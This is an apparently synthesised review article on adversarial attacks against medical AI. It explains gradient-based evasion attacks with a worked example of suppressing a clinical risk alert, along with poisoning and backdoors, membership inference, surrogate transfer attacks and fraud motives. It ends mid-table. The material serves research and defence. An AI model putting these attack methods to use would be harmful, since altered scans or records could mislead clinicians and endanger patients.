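# Adversarial attacks on medical AI: why laboratory results often fail to hold in real clinical systems

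## How attacks on medical AI work, and what lies between a model and a patient

Medical AI is software that classifies scans, estimates a patient's risk from blood results and vital signs, or drafts and summarises clinical text. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately manipulates a model's inputs, training data or outputs so that the model makes mistakes or reveals information. Researchers have published hundreds of these attacks, mostly using public datasets and models they trained themselves.

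It is much less clear how far those results carry over to a hospital. *Security and Privacy in Machine Learning for Health Systems* (de Aguiar, Traina and Traina, 2023) reviews 40 papers from 2018 to 2022, 17 of them on attacks, and lists real-world environments among the open challenges. It describes building an attack for such an environment as hard because "the attack may have another behavior that needs fixing in the modeling phase". An attack that worked on the researcher's own copy of a model may act differently inside a deployed system, meaning the model together with the data feeds, software, thresholds, monitoring and staff around it. The researcher then has to change the assumptions. The paper covers this difficulty in one sentence and does not explain which part of the environment changes the attack, or by how much. An analysis has to begin with how the attacks work and which steps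 separate a model from a patient.

### Kinds of attack and degrees of knowledge

An evasion attack changes an input to a finished model so that the model gives a wrong answer. For example, an attacker might alter a photograph of a melanoma so that the model classifies it as benign. In a poisoning attack, which happens earlier, the attacker adds or changes records in the training data, and the developer unknowingly trains a model that misbehaves. In one form of poisoning, the backdoor, the model misbehaves only when an input contains a pattern that the attacker chose. Ordinary accuracy tests tend to miss a backdoor because ordinary patients' data do not contain the pattern. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require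 control over both the training data and the later inputs.

In membership inference, an attacker who already holds a person's record uses the model's outputs to work out whether that record was in the training data. Models often give more confident answers on records they were trained on, and the attacker looks for that difference. If the developer trained the model on patients of an HIV clinic, learning that a person's record was included discloses a diagnosis. Language models introduced the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them. Availability attacks slow a system down or make it useless.

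Comparing these attacks requires a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Attackers fall into three categories by what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters. A black-box attacker sees its outputs at most. A grey-box attacker knows something in between, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues concede that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions, and say the main reason to run them is to test a system against the worst case. They consider black-box attacks the most practical because these need only the interface that ordinary users have.

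They also single out the feature representation, the way software turns raw data into the numbers a model receives, as an important piece of grey-box knowledge in healthcare. An attacker may know all of a patient's potassium results and still not know whether the model takes the latest, the highest or a daily average. Without knowing that, it is hard to tell which change would matter.

Researchers use these labels differently. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who had full access to the model while building a generator of altered images, but no access afterwards. That is much more access than most hospital outsiders could expect to get, so it is more useful to look at a study's set-up than at its label.

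### Two gradient methods and a small example

Most white-box evasion attacks use the model's gradient. During training, a developer adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, does this in a single step:

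$$\hat{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x), y)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the original input, $y$ the correct answer, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ the loss. The gradient $\nabla_x L$ measures how fast the loss rises as each input value rises. The sign function keeps only the direction of each rate, as plus or minus one. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ is the largest change the test allows to any one value.

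Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the step with a smaller step size $\alpha$. In the notation of Dong and colleagues:

$$\hat{x}^{t+1} = \Pi_{B(x,\epsilon)}\left(\hat{x}^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla L(\hat{x}^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

After each step the operator $\Pi$ checks every value and pulls back any that has strayed more than $\epsilon$ from the original. The repetition helps because the gradient of a deep network changes as the input moves, so a direction that was right at the start may be wrong halfway. (The method climbs the loss, despite its name. The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.)

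A deep network is not necessary to see the effect. As *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* recalls, Goodfellow showed that linear models are vulnerable too. Take a made-up risk score with three inputs, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, with weights 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5 and an intercept of −0.2. The weighted sum is

$$z = 1.2 \times 0.4 - 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.2 - 0.2 = 0.14$$

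and the usual logistic formula, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns this into a risk of 0.535. The software alerts a doctor at 0.5 or above, so this patient triggers an alert.

Now an attacker wants to suppress the alert and can change each input by at most 0.1. The gradient method lowers the two inputs with positive weights and raises the one with the negative weight, which gives 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1. The sum drops to −0.11 and the risk to 0.4725, below the threshold. Together, these small changes lower the sum by 0.25, which is 0.1 times the total of the absolute weights (2.5). PGD would end at the same point because the gradient of this simple score has the same signs everywhere.

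Suppose next that the first input is age, which the hospital takes from its registration system and the attacker cannot change. With the other two inputs, the attacker can shift the sum by only 0.13. The risk falls to 0.5025, the alert still fires, and the attack fails. Only the attacker's access has changed, and the same model would fail a test that let the attacker change every input. The score is not safe, however, because fixing the age only raises the budget the attacker needs from 0.056 to about 0.108, and an attacker with a slightly larger budget would succeed.

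Images are easier targets than this score because they have many more inputs. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000, and changes far too small to see can add up across all of them. Dong and colleagues describe a similar explanation from Goodfellow, that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly in a space with very many dimensions. A patient record has far fewer values, and some, like age, are hard to alter without someone noticing.

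### The 2018 experiments on eye, chest and skin images

Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues brought the subject to wide attention in medicine with *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018). They built three image classifiers modelled on well-known systems of the time, one each for detecting diabetic eye disease serious enough for a referral, a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, and melanoma in close-up photographs of skin. All three used public data and the same standard network, ResNet-50.

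The team attacked each model with PGD, using 20 steps and a budget of 0.02, and with adversarial patches, which are visible and can be placed on any image. In the white-box version, they computed the attack on the target model itself. In what they called the black-box version, they computed it on a surrogate, a separately trained stand-in, and then tried the altered images on the target. An attack that succeeds this way is said to transfer. Because the surrogate had the same architecture as the target, this was really a grey-box attack. As a control, the team pasted on patches made from ordinary medical images. The table gives the share of images each model classified correctly, which for attacked images is called robust accuracy.

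| Images | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, from the surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, from the surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Ordinary image patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The white-box attacks lowered the AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks sick patients above healthy ones, from between 0.86 and 0.94 to zero. Chance would give 0.5, and zero means the models ranked every sick patient below every healthy one. Covering part of an image with an ordinary patch, as a control, also hurt performance, most of all for the skin model, but far less than a computed patch did.

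It was useful to learn in 2018 that accurate medical classifiers could fail completely, but the skin results also show how much an attack depends on access to the model. When PGD used the target model itself, no images were classified correctly. When it used a closely related model, more than a third still were. Every test also fed the altered file directly to the network, without passing it through a scanner, archive or hospital software.

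Finlayson and colleagues describe the motives for attacking medical AI as mainly financial. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and they cite an estimate that medical fraud amounted to up to $272 billion in 2011. A dermatologist who earns a fee for each procedure might want software to confirm that surgery is necessary. A drug company might want scans in a clinical trial to show shrinking tumours. An insurer could have the opposite interest to the dermatologist, and alter mildly positive eye images to shift the software's result towards negative and avoid paying for operations.

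These scenarios were hypothetical, and most of them required an insurer or regulator to base payments or approvals on a model's output, which the team expected but did not observe. A dishonest doctor could also submit another patient's image instead of altering one. The paper argues that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs are nearly as individual as fingerprints, so a checking program could catch a swapped image, whereas a slightly altered one would still match the right patient. That is a fair answer where such checks exist, but elsewhere a doctor could still use the simpler method. The paper also mentions a Florida dermatologist, sentenced to 22 years after more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures, whose fraud did not involve attacking a model.

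### The path of a scan and a blood result

When a typical hospital takes a chest X-ray, the machine's own software turns the detector's readings into an image, and the result depends on the exposure settings and how the patient stood. The machine sends the file to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores the hospital's images. A copy then goes to the AI software, which may run on a hospital server or at a cloud provider. Preprocessing code shrinks the copy to the size the model accepts and rescales its brightness. The model produces a number, and a threshold turns the number into a flag, which might move the scan up the radiologist's queue. The radiologist opens the full-size image from the archive, usually with older scans and the referral note beside it.

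A blood result reaches the model by a different route. A nurse draws the sample, an analyser measures it, and the laboratory's system adds a unit and a time and sends the value to the patient's electronic record. The risk software retrieves it, often through FHIR, a standard interface for reading and changing health records. Its preprocessing code picks one value out of several, converts units, fills in missing values and rescales the data. The model then combines the result with age, blood pressure and other inputs. If the score passes the threshold, an alert reaches a nurse or doctor, who may examine the patient or order the test again.

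In the small example above, the attacker gave three numbers directly to the model. In a hospital, the attacker has to change those numbers somewhere on their way to the model, and every later step can alter or undo the change. Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels and may erase a fine pattern. Heart monitors and similar devices filter their signals, as the survey *SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes. A repeat blood test replaces a false value with a true one. The alert threshold also matters, since a hospital that set it at 0.45 would still catch the attacked patient from the example, whose risk was 0.4725.

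Who can notice an alteration also depends on where it is made. If someone alters an X-ray before it enters the archive, the model and the radiologist both receive the altered version. If someone alters only the copy sent from the archive to the model, the radiologist still sees the original, and their reading may contradict the model's flag.

Some conditions along the route help an attacker. De Aguiar and colleagues mention attacks that exploit the image-shrinking step itself, so preprocessing is not a reliable defence. Finlayson and colleagues observe that hospitals take medical images in standard positions and exposures, so an attacker avoids the shifting light and angles that make it hard to fool a self-driving car. They also describe hospital software as slow and expensive to update, so a weakness may stay for years. One defence they propose is for the imaging device to store a hash,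 a short digital fingerprint, of each picture as it takes it. This would expose any later change to the file, but not a patch that was already in front of the lens when the device took the picture.

By their description, about five vendors held half the American market for record systems, hundreds of others shared the rest, and even two installations from one vendor could use different terms for the same thing. No universal check on the integrity of messages existed across these systems, which helps an attacker. But because the systems vary so much, an attack prepared for one hospital's data fields may not fit another's.

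A robustness test of the model alone covers none of these steps. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* calls for tests of specific clinical failures, including variation in how devices acquire data, missing or corrupted inputs, and breakdowns in other services the model depends on. Most of these problems occur in hospitals even without an attacker.

### Who can reach which step

Chang and colleagues list seven types of attacker, with their motives and likely access. They also asked 106 healthcare workers in the United States to rate how feasible various kinds of access would be for each type. The last two columns of the table give the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning more feasible access.

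| Attacker | Possible motive | Within reach | Altering inputs | Altering training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Insurance fraud, sick leave, avoiding stigma | Self-reported data, especially in telemedicine | 2.40 | 2.19 |
| Healthcare practitioner | Billing fraud, justifying extra procedures | Input data and first outputs | 4.58 | 4.78 |
| Cloud provider | Extracting patient records | Anything from training data to the model itself | 4.53 | 4.92 |
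| Outside organisation, such as an insurer | Profit from the model's decisions | Little directly; probably works with others | 4.01 | 4.16 |
| Healthcare researcher | Influencing drug research | Original datasets and models that others build on | 4.34 | 4.10 |
| Rival company | Discrediting or copying a competitor | Queries, with expert knowledge of the field | 3.56 | 3.56 |
| Cybercriminal | Ransom, theft | Hospital IT systems; outside documents that language models retrieve | 5.18 | 5.14 |

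The parties on this list have access to different points on the two data paths. Patients can influence the start of the path through what they report, but they have little control over a laboratory value or a stored scan. Practitioners work at both ends, where data go in and where the flag comes out. A cloud provider handles the data in between and may also hold the model, which makes it one of the few parties with something like white-box access. Researchers usually assume that such a provider is "honest but curious", meaning it runs the service correctly while trying to learn what it can from the data.

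The ratings are opinions. Most of the largest respondent groups worked outside IT: they were nurses, pharmacists and healthcare managers. Only one of the 106 respondents was a healthcare IT administrator, who would know who can change data in which systems. Access also doesn't show what an attacker would want to do. A criminal who gets into an image archive can lock it and demand a ransom, which takes less skill than altering pixels so that one model misreads one patient. Other work pairs attackers with systems in more detail. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, for example, an insider with PACS access corrupts the training of a pneumonia model and stays hidden for an estimated six to twelve months. These scenarios are reasoned, but nobody has run them as experiments.

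### Where the research has gone

Most published work concentrates on a few types of attack and medical uses. Of 109 papers on the security and privacy of healthcare AI, Chang and colleagues found that about 39% dealt with evasion and only about 7% with availability. About 36% concerned diagnostic images, and 2% concerned disease risk prediction, the kind of model in the example above.

Of the healthcare workers in their survey, by contrast, 64.2% reported AI in features of the electronic record and 47.2% in administrative work, while relatively few mentioned imaging. These figures probably understate imaging, because nurses and pharmacists may not see what runs in a radiology department. By one 2024 count that the survey cites, about three-quarters of the AI products that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared were for radiology. The interest in images is therefore reasonable, but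 it leaves record-based software, which many more staff seem to use, with very little testing.

Research also favors white-box attacks, which assume full access to the model. Dong and colleagues found that most of the attacks on medical images they surveyed were of this kind, although they consider attacks with limited or no queries closer to practice. Later papers show the same pattern and often acknowledge it. *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems* (2025) relies mainly on simulated white-box attacks and notes that real attackers often face more constraints. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) leaves tests of transfer and repeated queries to future work, but acknowledges that they would give a fuller picture of real-world risk.

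Chang and colleagues give two practical reasons why research stays in controlled settings. First, privacy law and hospital policy keep researchers from using most patient data, so they use the few public collections. Second, an attack on a working clinical system could harm someone. The team says its own experiments face similar limits.

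## Attacks prepared on one model and tried on another

An outside attacker normally cannot inspect a hospital's model, so they have to prepare the attack on a substitute, called a surrogate. The surrogate that Finlayson and colleagues used in 2018 had the same design and training data as the target, but a real outsider would have to guess both. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, measured how much a wrong guess weakens the attack. To their knowledge, every earlier study of transfer between medical image models had trained both models on the same data.

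### Why the two models have to be alike

The small risk score from the previous section is enough to see the mechanism. There the attacker knew the weights (1.2, −0.8 and 0.5), and changes of 0.1 to each input lowered the weighted sum by 0.25. An attacker who does not know them has to build a surrogate score, with weights $w'_i$, and follow those instead. Because the gradient sign method uses only the signs, the target's sum changes by

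$$\Delta z = -\epsilon \sum_i w_i \operatorname{sign}(w'_i)$$

If all three signs agree, the sum falls by the full 0.25. If the surrogate has one sign wrong, whether the attack transfers depends on which one. If the third weight's sign is wrong, the attacker raises the third input when lowering it would have helped. The sum then falls by only 0.15, but the risk ends at 0.4975, just under the threshold of 0.5, so the attack still transfers. If the second weight's sign is wrong instead, the sum falls by only 0.09, the risk ends at 0.5125 and the alert still fires.

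Deep networks have too many weights to compare one by one, so researchers compare their decision boundaries. A decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible images that separates those a model classifies as sick from those it classifies as healthy. An attack pushes an image across the surrogate's boundary. Bortsova and colleagues cite earlier measurements in which the boundaries of different networks were closer to each other, on average, than to the images, so a push that crosses one boundary will often cross the other too. Anything two models have in common may bring their boundaries closer together.

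### The experiment on eye, chest and tissue images

The attacker in this study wants any wrong answer, not a particular one. They can make only subtle changes to an image, after training has finished, and the altered file goes straight into the network. They cannot query the target or see its parameters. The team varied how much the attacker had guessed correctly about the target's starting point, training data and design.

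The team used three public collections of images, containing 88,702 photographs of the retina, 112,120 chest X-rays and 327,680 small patches of lymph node tissue, some with breast cancer that had spread. After setting test images aside, they randomly divided the rest into two halves, with no patient in both. Each half of the retina collection held about 39,000 images. They always trained the target on the first half, and trained the surrogate on either the same half or the other one. They used two standard network designs, Inception-v3 and Densenet-121, and paired each target with a surrogate of the same design or the other one.

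The perturbation budget was 0.02 on a brightness scale from −1 to 1, or a hundredth of the full range. The lead researchers looked at examples and picked the largest change that still seemed subtle on all three kinds of image, though it was already faintly visible on X-rays. They say a blinded study with medical experts would have been a better way to judge subtlety.

Any noise can spoil an image, so the team checked whether the computed patterns did more harm than noise of the same strength, which they made by randomly shuffling each pattern's values across the pixels. With the single-step gradient method, the computed patterns lowered the AUC on eye images from 0.86 to 0.44, while the shuffled ones left it at 0.85. On chest and tissue images, the shuffled noise had no measurable effect. At three times the budget, however, shuffled noise alone lowered the AUC on eye images to 0.73. A test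 with a large budget therefore partly measures how a model copes with bad images, not just how vulnerable it is to computed patterns.

### Shared pretraining

Few developers have enough medical images to train a large network from scratch. Most take one already trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million everyday photographs, and continue its training on medical images. The alternative, random initialisation, starts the network with random parameters. The table shows the AUC when both models learned from the same medical data. The attack figures are averages over two gradient methods and both designs.

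| Target and surrogate | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pretrained, no attack | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Both pretrained, same design | 0.00 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Both pretrained, different designs | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Both random, no attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Both random, same design | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Both random, different designs | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

On eye images, pretraining made models better but also more vulnerable to attacks prepared on another model. Part of the reason may be that two pretrained networks of the same design start with identical parameters. This can't fully explain the effect, because transfer also rose between networks of different designs, which have no parameters in common. Bortsova and colleagues think pretrained networks also keep some of the visual features they learned from photographs, and so remain similar.

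The attack on the eye model worked so well because both the target and the surrogate were pretrained. When the surrogate had the same design but started from random weights, the pretrained target still scored 0.80.

Tissue images showed the opposite pattern, as attacks transferred more between randomly initialized models than between pretrained ones. Pretraining raised unattacked performance by 0.08 on eye images, by 0.03 on X-rays and not at all on tissue, and the team suggests that a network that gains little from ImageNet also retains little of what it learned there. This is plausible, but three types of image are little evidence for a general rule. If the explanation were right, one would also expect pretraining to have no effect on transfer for tissue images, but the team found a reversed effect.

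### Different training data and different designs

To separate the other two factors, the team started every model from random parameters and changed only the surrogate's data, its design or both.

| Surrogate | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same design, same data | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same design, other half of the data | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Different design, same data | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
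| Different design, other half of the data | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

Attacks were weaker in all three fields when the surrogate had learned from different patients than the target model, even though its images came from the same collection and there were about as many of them. On eye images, changing the training data weakened the attack about as much as changing the model's design. On X-rays and tissue images, changing the design weakened it more, and changing the data as well made little further difference. Attacks were also weaker when the surrogate had fewer images to learn from. A surrogate of the same design as the eye model lowered that model's score to 0.56 when trained on all the other patients' images, but only to 0.75 when trained on half of them.

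Neither design was safer across the board. Which of the two proved more vulnerable depended on the kind of image and on the surrogate.

Two random halves of one collection are about as similar as separate datasets can be. A hospital's own images come from other machines and other patients, so the gap between a real outside attacker's data and the hospital's is probably wider than in this experiment. Still, even the least favourable surrogate in the table lowered the eye model's score from 0.86 to 0.66, which is too low for any screening programme.

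### A target that learned from few images

A hospital or small company may have only a few thousand images of its own. To imitate this, the team trained the target models on a tenth of the first half of the data, or 3,906 photographs for eye images. It trained the surrogate on all of the second half, about ten times as many images. In each pair, either both models were pretrained or both started from random weights.

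| Target | Eye | Chest | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no attack | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Pretrained, surrogate of same design | 0.13 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Pretrained, surrogate of different design | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| Random, no attack | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Random, surrogate of same design | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Random, surrogate of different design | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

In the eye column, an AUC of 0.88 means that, given one patient who needs a referral and one who does not, the pretrained model scores the first higher 88 times out of 100. This falls to 13 under attacks prepared on a surrogate of the same design, and to 45, slightly worse than chance, when the surrogate has a different design.

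The randomly initialised model falls from 61 to 60, so it keeps 99% of its original performance, against 15% for the pretrained model. A buyer who saw only those percentages would choose the wrong model, because the randomly initialised one hardly worked to begin with. It put 39 pairs out of 100 in the wrong order without any attack. It had probably learned too little about eye disease to react to a pattern that disrupts what the surrogate had learned. A model that ignored the image and answered at random would look even more stable. The experiment also did not include an attack computed on the randomly initialised model itself, so an attacker with access to its parameters might succeed where the surrogate's attack failed.

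In the tissue column, by contrast, the random model began at 0.81, slightly better than the pretrained one, and lost only two or three points. The model was usable and outsiders with a surrogate could hardly disturb it, so a small private dataset may give real protection in some fields. The chest models fall in between, since neither version was good before the attack.

### Attacks built from everyday photographs

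Keeping patient images private may not protect a hospital's model, despite what the results on training data might suggest. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (2022), Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto used 100,000 everyday photographs and no medical images to compute universal perturbations, which are single fixed patterns that work on many images. The same three researchers had computed such patterns from medical images in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (2021).

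The targets were pretrained networks further trained on skin photographs, retinal scans or chest X-rays. Against the Inception-v3 models, patterns computed from non-medical photographs changed the answer on about 80% of skin images, 50% of X-rays and 40–60% of retinal scans. Patterns computed from medical images changed more answers, and random patterns changed far fewer. Minagi and colleagues attribute the success of the patterns from non-medical photographs to the fact that a pretrained network changes little when it learns from medical images, so it still responds to both kinds of image in similar ways.

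Minagi and colleagues' method needed no medical data, but it did need the target model's own parameters, which Bortsova and colleagues had not let their attacker use. Minagi and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that many developers publish their models and that an attacker might estimate the parameters of a model built on a standard network. The first point is fair for published models, but they did not test the second. A hospital running a vendor's closed product can conclude only that keeping patient images private would not protect the model if its parameters leaked.

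In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) examined the risk of building on standard networks, using general images. They trained 352 models on top of publicly available pretrained networks and compared about 20,000 pairs of target and surrogate models. Having the public network that the target was built on helped an attacker about as much as knowing everything else about how the target's developers had adapted it. None of these models were medical, but medical developers often build theirs the same way.

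Arakelyan and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict whether a particular altered image would fool an unseen model. This matters for fraud because a doctor who wants software to approve one patient's operation may get only one attempt. A method that works on half of all images would be of little use to that doctor, though an insurer with thousands of claims could accept that success rate.

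### Newer networks, and what a success rate leaves out

Since 2020, many developers of pathology software have turned to foundation models, large networks trained on as many as millions of slides that other developers can adapt to their own tasks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, computed a fixed pattern on one of these models and tried it on six others, using images of bowel tissue that had played no part in computing it. One model's accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52%, and another's from 96.42% to 48.69%. An attack can therefore severely affect a model that shares no parameters with the one it was prepared on, although the effect varied a lot between targets. The wrong answers were spread over several tissue types, differently for each model, so such an attack could disrupt a laboratory but would not let a fraudster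 choose the diagnosis.

Results for models that handle both images and text are just as uneven. *When Background Matters* (2026) reports an attack success score of 0.672 on one general open model, 0.408 on a closed commercial one and 0.340 on a specialised medical one.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison on medical images. It tested four convolutional networks, which analyse an image starting from small neighbourhoods of pixels, and three vision transformers, which relate distant parts of the image directly. The tests covered 3,500 combinations, using four datasets, seven attack methods and five budgets. Attacks prepared on one transformer and tried on another had an average success rate of 91.1–93.4%, compared with 72.0–82.4% between different convolutional networks. The study did not test attacks from one family on the other.

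Curl and colleagues raised the limit on how much an attack could change the image sixteenfold, from a nearly invisible change to an obvious one, but the success rate between convolutional networks stayed between 75.5% and 79.0%. The success rate also had almost no correlation with how badly the attack degraded the image. They conclude that success rate alone is a poor measure of risk, because a change that no radiologist would notice can succeed as often as one that everybody would.

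The advice is good, but their own numbers may have a simpler explanation. The networks kept their ImageNet parameters and were not trained on medical images, and an attack counted as a success whenever the answer after the change was wrong. A network that guesses among nine tissue types will be wrong about 89% of the time without any attack. Much of the high, flat success rate could therefore come from errors the networks would have made anyway. With the trained eye models of Bortsova and colleagues, larger budgets did much more damage. The repeated gradient method lowered the AUC to 0.72 at a budget of 0.01, to 0.56 at 0.02 and to 0.34 at 0.06. The 91% for transformers should not be taken as an estimate of the danger to a working medical model.

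A success rate can also hide which mistakes a model makes. Minagi and colleagues measured a 50% success rate on X-ray test images, half of which showed pneumonia. Under attack, the model called most of the images normal, so it missed most of the patients with pneumonia.

### What developers can do, and what it costs them

Bortsova and colleagues advise developers to first ask whether any user has a motive to manipulate the system's output and could alter its input without anyone noticing. If so, they recommend using explicit defences and publishing less about the system's design, pretraining and training data. They also suggest relying less on standard designs and public datasets, and training from random initial weights, but only in addition to other defences and where performance does not suffer much. They would keep the evaluation methods and data public so that others can check that the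 system is safe.

Giving up pretraining can reduce a model's performance. On eye images it lowered the AUC from 0.94 to 0.86, and from 0.88 to 0.61 when the target model had few training images. In experiments by Minagi and colleagues, accuracy on skin images fell from 87.7% to 79.2%, even with six times as many rounds of training, while accuracy on retinal scans and X-rays hardly fell. The protection was also inconsistent. On retinal scans, patterns made from photographs still changed 75.3% of a randomly initialised model's answers, though at twice the earlier strength. For tissue images with plenty of data, giving up pretraining might even help an attacker who did the same.

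For eye screening this looks like a bad trade, because every patient would get a worse model whether or not anyone attacked it. Keeping the pretrained network's name private avoids that harm and, judging by the results on general images, denies an attacker one of the most useful facts. The protection is modest, since many developers choose from the same few standard networks and an attacker can guess which one was used.

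Explicit defences can also make a model less accurate when there is no attack. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, ran nine transfer attacks against general-image models, some of which had defences such as training on altered images. On a standard set of small pictures, the attacks raised the average error of undefended models from about 6% to 77% when the surrogate was also undefended. For defended models, the error rose from about 12% to at most 21%, averaged over the attacks. The defended models therefore made about twice as many mistakes without an attack, but the two groups contained different networks, so the defence may not account for the whole gap.

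The same team tested whether a developer gains by hiding that a model has a defence. Secrecy helped in 11 of 18 comparisons, by between 0.02 and 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven. That benefit is very small compared with a buyer's interest in knowing whether a model is defended. The team also found that tests using only undefended surrogates can make a defended model look much safer than it is.

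Medical developers also cannot assume that a defence will work as well as it does on general images. Hirano and colleagues retrained their medical classifiers on altered images, but this made the models more resistant to universal perturbations in very few cases.

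## Chest X-ray models tested on data from several hospitals

A model that reads chest X-rays in one hospital was often trained on another hospital's images. Bortsova and colleagues could not test this situation because they split a single collection between attacker and target. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*, attacked models trained on collections from Maryland, California, Boston and Spain. They concluded that the same model can look robust or fragile depending on the images and the scoring method. That is probably right, but their figures support it less than they appear to, because the paper never reports the models' scores on the same measure without an attack.

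### Sixteen earlier papers

The team first reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021 about attacks on chest X-ray models. Each paper used only one collection of X-rays. Nine tested only one network design, and only five considered an attacker with less than full knowledge of the model. Seven included a defence, but the team considered only two of those defences strong.

Nine of the papers also reduced diagnosis to a yes-or-no question, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia. Ghamizi and colleagues think this makes models look more robust than they are, since a network that scores many diseases at once should be easier to push from one answer to another. The evidence is mixed, and they cite an experiment by Ma and colleagues in which PGD, the repeated gradient attack, succeeded more than 99% of the time with two, three or four labels, but slightly less often as the number of labels grew.

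### How X-rays differ from ordinary test pictures

Researchers developed most robustness tests on collections like ImageNet, where each photograph has one main subject. A chest X-ray can show several important findings at once, such as an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs and pneumonia. If an altered image makes a model miss one of these but still detect the other two, its answer is only partly right.

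Radiologists also disagree about what an image shows. Ghamizi and colleagues cite a 1959 study in which readers made errors on 32% of abnormal chest films. CheXpert, the Stanford collection, therefore labels each disease as present, absent or uncertain. It is hard to call a model's changed answer an error when two competent readers would have disagreed about the original image.

The labels add to the problem because software extracted most of them from written reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, reproduce a report that found nothing to suggest pneumonia, but which the software labeled as pneumonia. If an attack made a model stop predicting pneumonia for that patient, a robustness test would count the correct answer as a successful attack. They also asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of two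 large collections, and the radiologists disagreed with a substantial share of the labels.

A plain success rate also counts all errors equally, even though some do more harm than others. Confusing two diseases that need the same treatment may hardly affect the patient, while confusing two that need different treatments can be dangerous.

### Partial credit for partly correct answers

To deal with several diseases at once, Ghamizi and colleagues propose k-robust accuracy. It compares the $k$ diseases that the model scores highest, $\operatorname{top}_k(\hat{y})$, with the top $k$ in the reference labels, $\operatorname{top}_k(y)$:

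$$\operatorname{acc}_k(x, y) = \frac{|\operatorname{top}_k(\hat{y}) \cap \operatorname{top}_k(y)|}{k}$$

Suppose the reference lists an enlarged heart, fluid and pneumonia. After an attack, the model's top three predictions are fluid, pneumonia and a collapsed lung. Two of the three are correct, so the image scores 2/3, regardless of their order. The k-robust accuracy is the average score over all attacked images. With $k = 1$, only the model's first choice counts.

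The team applied this to six publicly available models with the same design, DenseNet-121. Five were each trained on one collection: NIH (112,000 images from the US National Institutes of Health in Maryland), CheXpert (224,000), PadChest (160,000, from Spain), MIMIC (from Boston) and RSNA. The sixth was trained on NIH, CheXpert and PadChest combined. Each model scores 18 diseases. For each test, the team drew 5,120 images at random and attacked them with 25 steps of PGD, changing each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range. This limit is about 40% of the one Bortsova and colleagues used.

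The table gives k-robust accuracy in percent under attacks computed on the model itself. Each cell shows the score for the first choice, then for the top three.

| Model trained on | NIH images | CheXpert images | PadChest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 13.78 / 21.41 | 34.38 / 43.03 | 3.31 / 13.88 |
| CheXpert | 1.62 / 6.28 | 0.88 / 9.03 | 1.31 / 19.47 |
| PadChest | 8.25 / 34.94 | 11.78 / 22.66 | 12.06 / 53.59 |
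| MIMIC | 8.16 / 27.94 | 5.72 / 40.84 | 17.47 / 49.25 |
| RSNA | 8.09 / 21.16 | 5.38 / 17.00 | 7.22 / 16.38 |
| First three combined | 4.78 / 32.12 | 5.56 / 19.09 | 8.62 / 37.69 |

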